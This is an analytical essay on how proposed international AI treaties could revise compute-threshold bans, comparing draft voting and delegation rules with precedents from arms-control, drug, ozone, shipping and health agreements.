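If safety research goes well, the Director-General might propose raising the ban's threshold from 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ FLOP. In the book draft, eight votes in a full council would again be enough to approve the change. Yet exempting a particular activity from the ban, such as medical research, takes a two-thirds majority, or ten votes. The draft therefore makes it easier to relax the ban for every developer than for a single activity. This looks like an oversight, and drafters could fix it by requiring at least as many votes for a general increase as for an exemption.

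Scher and colleagues require both governments to agree before the threshold changes, which they say protects the agreement against short-term pressure to relax it. If a proposal to raise the threshold fails, the 10²⁴ ban stays in force, as the more cautious government wants. But the less cautious government can also veto a reduction. Requiring consensus therefore favours caution only while the existing threshold is strict enough, and better training methods make it less strict over time.

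The emergency power could be dangerous because neither text restricts it to reductions. A Director-General might justify an increase by claiming that inaction was a security risk, because a country outside the treaty was close to building a dangerous system and the parties needed a stronger model to defend themselves. At the training speed Scher and colleagues assume, about 3,900 H100s could complete a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in 30 days. The higher limit might then lapse, but the model would still exist, so a mistaken increase may be impossible to undo. Drafters should therefore limit the emergency power to reductions, since a mistaken reduction would delay developers by only a month.

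A government that loses a vote could also leave. Both drafts require 12 months' notice, during which the departing state must give up its large chip clusters or make them permanently unusable. The remaining parties could still act against it, by force as a last resort, if it tried to develop superintelligence. These terms might deter a small country from leaving, but they are less likely to deter the United States or China. The book draft gives each of them only one of the 15 votes on a threshold that would restrict their companies most. Scher and colleagues avoid this problem by giving both a veto, and argue that an agreement is more flexible when fewer parties have to approve changes. That is true when the two governments agree, but a council of two cannot act when they disagree.

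### Other proposals from 2023 to 2025

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) had already proposed a ban at the same level, 10²⁴ FLOP, and regulation above 10²¹ FLOP. Article III covers changes to these thresholds. It requires the parties to meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the ban, and recognises that dangerous systems will need less compute over time. But it contains no voting rule and does not explain how a new threshold would become binding. Under the general law of treaties, a change to the thresholds in Article II would probably be an amendment that binds only the states that accept it.

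The parties would also have to negotiate in good faith to create an agency. It would adjust both thresholds and could lift the ban if it had compelling evidence that it could build human-level AI and superintelligence safely. The agency would have more power than any body in the 2025 drafts, because Miotti gives governments no veto over it. If the negotiations stalled, as talks on a scientific panel for the biological weapons treaty have, the yearly meeting would be the only way to update the threshold.

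Two drafting choices make the 2023 thresholds harder to revise. The ban covers the possession and use of AI systems as well as their development, so lowering the threshold from 10²⁴ to 10²³ FLOP would outlaw models already in legal use. Companies and their customers would have reason to oppose that. The draft also defines FLOP as calculations on 32-bit numbers, although developers now do most training with shorter ones. Read literally, that definition would leave out much of the compute in a modern run. The 2025 drafts convert the total to its 16-bit equivalent or count every operation in whatever format the developer used, and take the higher figure.

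Scholefield and colleagues would delegate more from the start. Under their proposed Conditional AI Safety Treaty of 2025, governments' AI safety institutes would set and revise the threshold and decide how to calculate it, and could add other measures. Developers above the threshold would need to convince the institutes that their models did not pose an unacceptable risk. This would put the decision close to the people who test models and avoid the wait for a conference. But the proposal does not explain how institutes from different countries would resolve a disagreement over the threshold. If each applied its own, developers could move to the country with the most lenient one. The treaty would also need China as a party, but the institutes Scholefield and colleagues listed in early 2025 did not include a Chinese one.

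*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance: Building the Pause Button* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) is mainly about preventing training runs above a compute threshold, through measures such as chip tracking and export controls, but a short passage suggests how to update the threshold. A panel of experts would meet regularly and compare models on a broad set of ability tests. When a model matched an earlier one despite being trained with less compute, the panel would adjust the threshold. For example, if a model trained with 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP did as well as one that had needed 10²⁵, the panel might cut the threshold to a fifth of its old value.

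Unlike the other proposals, this would give governments a reason for each change that they could check. Al Ramiah and colleagues concede that they do not know which tests to use, and recommend a substantial safety margin because testing is still imprecise. They want regulators to be able to act quickly on the panel's work, and cite the European Commission's power to amend its own threshold. They do not specify who would appoint the experts or whether governments could reject a revision. They also propose building compute limits into chips. If the parties did that, lowering the threshold would change little until someone updated the hardware.

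### Who decides when the limits relax

The drafts explain how to impose limits in much more detail than how to lift them. Scher and colleagues list some possible conditions for ending theirs, including years of success in alignment research, a consensus that the methods work and a global AI project under international monitoring. They leave the exact terms open. Finke (2026) argues in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that governments will want clearer terms before they join. None of the arms control and environmental agreements he surveyed set criteria for ending the whole treaty.

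Finke uses the term "relaxation condition" for a test that raises the compute limit once developers or governments meet it. He judges possible conditions by how accurately they reflect the remaining danger, how much sovereignty they leave to governments, how easily the parties can verify them, and whether earlier treaties have used similar conditions. He ranks accuracy first and sovereignty second.

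A council of safety experts could decide, but Finke has two main objections to giving it a broad question, such as how likely AI is to cause human extinction over the next 25 years. First, governments and experts may care about different dangers. A government might worry more about mass unemployment, for example, and the council about losing control of AI systems. Second, even if they agree on the dangers, governments may want to take more or less risk than the experts. In either case, governments would see the council as a limit on their sovereignty and be less willing to sign.

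These objections concern political judgement more than technical skill. Better experts would not remove them, because expertise cannot settle how much risk a country should accept in return for faster economic growth. The objections are weaker against a council that only lowers an outdated threshold so that it still covers abilities governments have already agreed to restrict.

Finke considers giving the council narrower questions, such as whether developers can prove that a model meets safety requirements, explain its outputs fully or make it resist attempts to draw out harmful content. He describes a recent experiment that shows how misleading a narrow test can be. Testers spent 3,000 hours attacking an AI system, and no single tester got harmful output in all ten test cases. After the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days. A council that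 had relied on the original result would have relaxed the limit too soon.

A period without serious accidents would not be enough to justify lifting the limits either, because the limits themselves might be the reason for it. Finke points out that someone who wanted to keep the limits could cause incidents on purpose. Companies that wanted the limits lifted would have an incentive to meet the wording of a condition without reducing the danger.

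Finke recommends postponing the choice. The compute limit would apply for five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing it, covering loss of control, catastrophic misuse and severe harm to society. Experts would do the technical work, but the conditions would need the parties' acceptance, much as under the ozone treaty. A party could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, a third of the period in the 2025 drafts. Finke chose four months because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre had taken about that long, and members might need to respond to a rival outside the agreement.

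If the parties cannot agree, they may extend the limit for two more years or let the agreement end. The plan's weakness is that an extension also requires agreement, so a government that wanted to resume large training runs could end the limit by rejecting both the conditions and the extension. Developers who expected this could spend the five years preparing to resume. The draft by Scher and colleagues has no end date, so the same deadlock would leave the limit in place. Governments may find an agreement that expires easier to join, but the expiry date gives the least cautious of them the strongest position at the end. Finke suggests that a chosen group of signatories could decide if unanimity seemed too unlikely. That would stop a smaller country from ending the limit by holding out, though the United States and China would both presumably insist on belonging to the group.

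## Speed, consent and expert influence compared

The draft AI treaties would let one official lower a compute threshold immediately, and governments would then have 30 days to approve the change. No official has that power under the older treaties. The table compares the drafts with those treaties, with US and EU rules, and with two recent attempts to change global rules, one on ships' greenhouse gas emissions and one on disease outbreaks. The times in the last column are only roughly comparable because they start from different events.

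| Change | Proposed by | Decided by | Voting rule | Opt-out | If governments do not agree | Time to legal effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear treaty: final documents of 2015, 2022 and 2026 | Conference president | All parties | Consensus | Any state can block | Existing text stands | None adopted since 2010 |
| Biological weapons ban: agreed reading that covers synthetic agents (2011) | Parties | All parties | Consensus | Any state can block | General ban still applies | On adoption, at a five-yearly conference |
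| Chemical weapons schedules: Novichoks | United States, Canada, Netherlands | All parties | Consensus, or two-thirds if that fails | None | Old list stands, but the general ban applies | 826 days from the attack; 600 from the proposal |
| Drug schedules: two nitazenes | WHO | 53-state Commission | Majority of those voting | None | Drug stays unlisted | 219 days from the experts' review |
| Ozone treaty: faster HCFC phase-out | Parties | All parties | Consensus, or two-thirds with a double majority | None | Older phase-out continues | At least 424 days from the proposals |
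| Ozone treaty: first HFC limits | Parties | All parties, then each state | Two-thirds, then 20 ratifications | A state need not ratify | HFCs stay uncontrolled | 808 days from adoption, after seven years of talks |
| Nuclear inspection lists | Nobody | 35-state Board, on experts' advice | Majority | None | Old lists stand | Never revised since 1997 |
| US computer export level (August 2000) | US officials | President | No vote | – | Old level stands | Immediate; 180 days for the notification level |
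| New measure of computer speed (2006) | United States and Japan | Wassenaar members, then each government | Consensus | Each government applies it separately | Old measure stands | About a year from the proposal; over ten from a 1995 warning |
| EU compute threshold | Commission | Commission | Parliament or Council can object | None | 10²⁵ FLOP stands until the Commission acts | Unchanged after 28 months |
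| Book's draft AI treaty | Director-General | 15-state council | Majority | None | Old threshold returns after 30 days | Immediate |
| Scher and colleagues' draft AI treaty | Director-General | United States and China | Both must agree | None | Old threshold returns, within 30 days | Immediate |
| Shipping emissions rules | IMO members | Parties to the air pollution annex | Two-thirds of those voting | Formal objection | No new limits | 2029 at the earliest, from approval in April 2025 |
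| Health regulations (2024 amendments) | WHO members | World Health Assembly | Assembly decision | Rejection or reservation | Old rules stand, but silence after adoption counts as acceptance | 475 days from adoption |

The Novichok listing came 27 months after the Salisbury attack. If the compute needed for a given ability fell threefold a year, a delay that long would leave a compute threshold about 12 times too high. The health regulations' 475 days would leave it about four times too high, and the shipping timetable roughly 60 times. If the compute needed fell sixfold a year, the Novichok delay would leave the threshold 58 times too high.

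The nitazene listings look quick partly because the 219-day count starts at the experts' review. Isotonitazepyne was first reported in 2023, between 29 and 41 months before the controls applied, a longer delay than in the Novichok case. In several other cases too, governments lost more time before a formal proposal than in the legal steps that followed. Shortening only the legal steps would leave much of the delay in place.

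### Who has the last word

No technical body in these treaties and laws can impose a new binding limit by itself. The European Commission comes closest, but it is a political executive, and EU legislators can veto its changes. WHO's experts can block a change to the 1961 drug schedules by recommending no change, as they did with coca, but they cannot amend the schedules on their own.

Technical staff do make the final decision on some smaller matters. The IAEA can change the quantities it uses to plan inspections, and a new edition of WHO's biosafety manual changes which laboratories governments are asked to report under the biological weapons treaty. Miotti's 2023 draft treaty would go much further by letting its agency change the compute thresholds without a government veto, which has no precedent among the existing treaties in the table.

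An expert body's formal powers are also a poor guide to its influence, which seems to fall as the stakes rise. In March 2026 the Commission on Narcotic Drugs accepted WHO's advice on three little-known drugs with no votes against. In 2020 it had rejected seven of WHO's eight recommendations on cannabis. WHO gave both sets of advice under the same treaties, so the results probably differed because governments cared more about cannabis.

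### The argument for delegation

The argument for giving a technical body real power over the threshold depends on four claims:

1. Definitions go out of date faster than conferences meet.
2. Experts can tell when a definition no longer fits.
3. Setting the threshold is a technical matter.
4. Governments will obey changes that they did not vote for.

There is strong evidence that five-yearly conferences would be far too slow to keep compute thresholds current, at any of the central estimates of algorithmic progress. The thresholds need more frequent decisions, but diplomats can make those too. The ozone treaty's parties meet every year, and an AI treaty's members could vote every three months. Governments would need to delegate decisions to a technical body only if they could not meet that often, or could not agree when they did.

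Experts have usually noticed when a definition was out of date. The Stanford study criticised the old measure of computer speed in 1995, specialists have found a dozen gaps in the nuclear inspection lists, and outside experts recommended a new EU threshold in 2025. The Novichoks were harder to identify because the chemical weapons treaty's scientific advisers had no reliable data on a secret programme. AI is more like that case, since companies keep their best training methods private. Experts who notice a problem can also do little about it if, like those advisers, they have no right to start the procedure for updating a definition.

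The claim that a threshold is a technical matter is the weakest of the four. Suppose engineers estimate a 5% chance that a model trained with 10²³ FLOP could help a novice make a biological weapon, rising to 30% at 3 × 10²³ FLOP and 90% at 10²⁴ FLOP. They can defend those estimates with evidence, but whether a ban should start at 5% or 30% depends on how a government weighs a possible attack against the benefits of the models it would lose.

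The choice also determines which companies are restricted, and in which countries. Imagine that three companies in two countries train models above 10²⁴ FLOP, while twelve companies in eight other countries train models between 10²³ and 10²⁴ FLOP. Lowering the threshold from 10²⁴ to 10²³ FLOP would raise the number of countries with restricted companies from two to ten. Governments have treated similar figures as political. Developing countries bargained over the baseline for HCFC cuts, and France and Germany wanted a higher EU compute threshold to spare their own companies.

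Drafters could separate findings from decisions, as the drug conventions try to do. Governments would then choose what probability to accept, such as 5%, and the technical body would convert that standard into a FLOP threshold. This conversion needs updating most often. It would still involve some judgement, because a body that believed the required compute was falling ninefold a year would set a much lower threshold than one that believed it was falling 3.5-fold.

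There is little evidence that governments will obey burdensome changes they opposed. The ozone treaty is the usual example of binding majority decisions, but the law professor Helfer points out in *Nonconsensual International Lawmaking* (2007) that its parties had until then adopted every adjustment by consensus. Helfer concluded that nobody had yet tested such procedures when states were fundamentally divided. The Novichok dispute also ended in consensus, after Russia got its own additions to the list. The Commission on Narcotic Drugs split 27 to 25 over cannabis, but that vote loosened a control, and the losing governments could keep stricter rules at home. No major power in these cases voted against a tighter limit on its own leading companies and then applied it.

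### The objection from consent

Lawyers have debated this kind of power for decades, mainly in environmental law. According to Fitzmaurice (2023), governments began to set up permanent conferences of the parties after the 1972 Stockholm conference on the environment, to manage treaties more efficiently and flexibly. In 2000, Robin Churchill and Geir Ulfstein described these conferences and their supporting bodies as "autonomous institutional arrangements", which can make their own decisions but are not full international organisations. Bodansky had predicted in *The Legitimacy of International Governance* (1999) that legitimacy would become a central issue as authority moved from national governments to the international level, because the process seemed insufficiently democratic.

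Rules that bind states without their approval help bring every relevant country under the same duty, but Helfer raises the more practical concern that they also make states less likely to comply, and no world police force can compel them. A government that dislikes a new rule can try to renegotiate it, look for an escape clause or leave the treaty, but Helfer thinks it will most plausibly just not comply. In an AI treaty, secret non-compliance could be worse than an open veto, because other governments might go on restraining their own developers without knowing that a rival had stopped.

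Compliance depends partly on what each country gains from keeping the rule. Helfer's clearest example of success is a resolution on terrorism that the UN Security Council adopted 17 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. It required all 191 UN members to criminalise the financing of terrorism, and took its main duties from a treaty that only four states had ratified. Most governments had good reason to cooperate, because terrorists can exploit any country that stays lax, and each country gains more from its own efforts when others act too. Compliance with environmental treaties is harder to secure, since a country can benefit from its neighbours' pollution cuts without making any itself.

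An AI treaty could resemble either case. If the American and Chinese governments both feared losing control of any superintelligence, including their own, each would gain from respecting a lower threshold as long as the other did, but each would gain from cheating if it mainly feared that the other would get ahead. The Security Council could also impose a threshold quickly. If the required compute fell threefold each year, a threshold would be only about 5% too high after 17 days. But the United States, China and Russia can each veto the Council's resolutions, so acting that quickly would again depend on their agreement.

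The main reply to the objection is that states consent in advance. They join a treaty knowing it has a procedure for updating the threshold, so a later change uses a power they have already granted. Similarly, Scott argues in *The Dynamic Evolution of International Environmental Law* that innovations in environmental treaties do not depart significantly from the principle of consent.

Helfer accepts that states agree to the procedure, but doubts that this settles the matter, because they can still refuse to follow its results. He also quotes the lawyer Christian Tomuschat, who called advance consent to amendments adopted by majority vote "a pure legal fiction". Jutta Brunnée, whose work Helfer also cites, considered ordinary treaty-making too slow for environmental problems. Yet besides the Montreal Protocol, she found only a few environmental treaties that let a conference change such important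 annexes without letting states opt out, and those required consensus.

Work on flexible agreements helps explain this caution. Barbara Koremenos has argued that governments facing an uncertain future often prefer agreements that they can renegotiate or allow to expire. Helfer compares flexibility clauses to insurance policies, because they let a state revise or even renounce its commitments if cooperation turns out badly. A technical body's power to lower a threshold instead exposes a country with a large AI industry to new costs. Governments may therefore grant that power only if they also get some protection against its use.

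Consent in advance is most convincing when the possible changes are narrow and foreseeable. A parliament that approves a power to add similar chemicals to a list has a fair idea of what it is accepting, but it knows much less if it approves a power to set a compute threshold at any level.

### Tacit acceptance and the carbon price on shipping

Governments have used tacit acceptance, a form of consent in advance, for about 50 years to update the main treaties on ship safety and pollution. According to *The what, why and what's next of the 2nd MEPC Extraordinary Meeting* (2025), by the shipping association BIMCO, changes to the pollution treaty usually cause little controversy. In 2025 governments tried to use the same procedure for a much larger change.

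The Net-Zero Framework is a set of amendments to the annex on air pollution. It would make ships above 5,000 gross tonnes meet fuel-emission limits that become stricter every year, and those above the limits could have to pay into a fund. The IMO explains the procedure for adopting it:

- Two-thirds of the annex's parties present and voting must adopt the amendments.
- The parties then have at least ten months to object.
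- The amendments fail if objections come from at least a third of the 108 parties, or from parties with at least half of the world's merchant tonnage.
- Otherwise they take effect six months later for every party that has not formally objected.

In April 2025 the IMO's environment committee approved the draft by 63 votes to 16, according to India Shipping News' *US fails to block world’s first global carbon price, but adoption delayed*. Support was weaker than it looked, since many states abstained and the United States did not attend.

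When the committee met in October to adopt the framework, the United States asked it to use explicit acceptance instead, Lloyd's List reported. Under that procedure, governments would have had to opt in after the vote. BIMCO reports that many members supported the idea. The change could have delayed the rules indefinitely, and because the text contained fixed dates, some duties might have applied to periods before the rules took effect.

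The US government had also threatened port levies, visa restrictions and tariffs, according to Bloomberg (2025). Ships & Ports' *Trump Administration Opposes IMO Net-Zero Framework Ahead of Adoption Vote* (2025) reported that four members of the US cabinet objected to what they considered a global carbon tax imposed by an unelected UN body. The IMO says the charge is not a tax, because it depends on a ship's performance and the money would go to cleaner shipping instead of national treasuries.

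The committee never voted on which procedure to use. It adjourned for a year by 57 votes to 49, with 29 states abstaining or absent, according to the law firm King & Spalding. The framework might well have failed anyway. If all 49 states that opposed the adjournment had been entitled to vote and had supported adoption, 25 votes against would have defeated it.

The procedure still worked for routine changes, but a large enough disagreement could stop governments from using it. In the spring of 2026 the committee created an emission control area in the North-East Atlantic, according to DNV's *IMO MEPC 84*. That amendment had been in the same package as the framework, and BIMCO had expected governments to separate it because few objected to it.

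Opponents later challenged the use of the annex. Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week* (2026) reported in November that several delegations thought mandatory payments fell outside it. The IMO's lawyers had advised that the parties could include a charge. An AI treaty could avoid some of this dispute by stating from the start that the simplified procedure covers the compute threshold, although governments might still argue about what counts as a change to the threshold.

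On 4 December 2026 governments put off adoption for a second time, according to World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026). They instead approved an outline for a new text. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) reports that the outline starts with a single emissions target that later splits into two, but does not specify when the split would happen or how strict the targets would be. Companies could also comply by investing in cleaner shipping, possibly at a profit. Most parties, including the EU, China and Brazil, had backed the original framework.

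Gao (2026) reports in *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty* that the rules would now take effect in 2029, two years later than planned. Talks resume in April 2027. The IMO's Secretary-General, Arsenio Dominguez, defended the decision not to force a vote, saying that a loss of unity could complicate later work on guidelines and certification. His concern is reasonable because the IMO relies on governments to enforce its rules, but the delay also rewarded the states that wanted weaker limits.

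Under tacit acceptance, silence counts as consent only after governments have adopted a change. The framework's opponents stopped it before that stage, so they never had to gather objections from a third of the parties. An AI treaty could instead start the objection period when the technical body publishes a new threshold, without a vote to adopt it first, so that adjourning a meeting would not delay the process. Governments might be less willing to accept such a rule because they would lose their best opportunity to block a change.

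### The US rejection of new health rules

The International Health Regulations also treat silence as consent, but they let each country opt out. WHO's members adopted amendments on 1 June 2024, and its Director-General notified governments on 19 September. According to UK Parliament records, the United Kingdom had ten months to decide whether to reject any of them, and it accepted them all. South Centre (2025) reports that the amendments became binding on 19 September 2025 for countries that had not opted out. WHO's new Pandemic Agreement, by contrast, needs ratification.

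The United States sent its rejection on 18 July 2025, one day before the deadline. In a joint statement, HHS and the State Department said the amendments expanded WHO's role in emergencies, used vague terms and had not had enough public input. They also objected that the amendments would have bound the United States even though it was withdrawing from WHO, and said that American voters should decide health policy, "not unelected global actors". A few other countries also rejected the amendments.

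Legally, consent in advance worked as intended. The United States used its right under the regulations to reject the amendments, and they still took effect for other countries. That outcome is tolerable for disease control, because countries that accept the rules can still share information and coordinate their responses. But if the United States or China rejected a lower compute threshold in an AI treaty, developers there could continue the training runs the change was meant to stop.

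The US government objected to unelected international officials in both disputes, although the health amendments and the shipping framework had little else in common. The same objection would apply at least as strongly to a technical body that could restrict American AI companies. Other administrations might not object, but a treaty that depends on the United States has to survive changes of government there.

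### Comparing the safeguards

Governments can limit a technical body's power to a fixed range. A treaty might let it set the threshold anywhere between 10²⁴ and 10²² FLOP, so every parliament would know the strictest rule it was accepting. The body would use up that range in about four years if the required compute fell threefold a year, and in under three if it fell sixfold. A review conference every two or three years could then agree on the next range. If the conference failed to agree, the body could still lower the threshold to the bottom of the old range, where it would stay. That would be much safer than leaving it at 10²⁴.

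A supermajority rule can make a threshold harder or easier to change, depending on whether it applies to approving changes or blocking them. Certain amendments to the International Monetary Fund's rules bind every member once three-fifths of members, with 85% of the voting power, approve them, so any group with more than 15% of the votes can block one. EU governments, by contrast, need a large majority to stop the Commission from changing its compute threshold. An AI treaty could combine the two approaches, requiring broad approval to raise a ban's threshold and a large majority to block a reduction.

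Full opt-outs protect national consent best, but they are the worst fit for an AI treaty because so much depends on a few countries. The partial opt-out in the 1971 drug convention is a better model. Under a similar rule, a state that rejected a lower compute threshold would still have to report its training runs and admit inspectors. The runs would continue, but the state could not opt out in secret.

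Expiry dates can apply to a body's power, as in the EU, or to the thresholds it sets, as in the draft AI treaties' emergency clauses. If a lowered threshold expires by default, governments that want a looser rule only have to delay. Automatic renewal, which the EU uses, prevents this but still lets governments end the arrangement if they agree that it has gone wrong.

Published reasons make a decision easier to challenge. Esty (2006), in *Good Governance at the Supranational Scale*, argues that international bodies should make more systematic use of the administrative law that governs national regulators, and treats expertise as another source of legitimacy. But a duty to give reasons achieves little by itself if auditors report only after a change has taken effect, as with US export controls. If a full explanation would reveal a dangerous training method, an AI body could publish its conclusions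 and let experts from several governments check the confidential evidence before the threshold changed.

The conflict-of-interest rules of the ozone and chemical weapons treaties let industry experts serve if they disclose their interests. For AI, disclosure may not be enough, since a few developers hold much of the relevant knowledge. The technical body could take evidence from those developers' staff but exclude them from decisions on the threshold. It should also consider that some companies may want a stricter rule. A developer with permission to train large models might support a low threshold because it would keep out smaller competitors.
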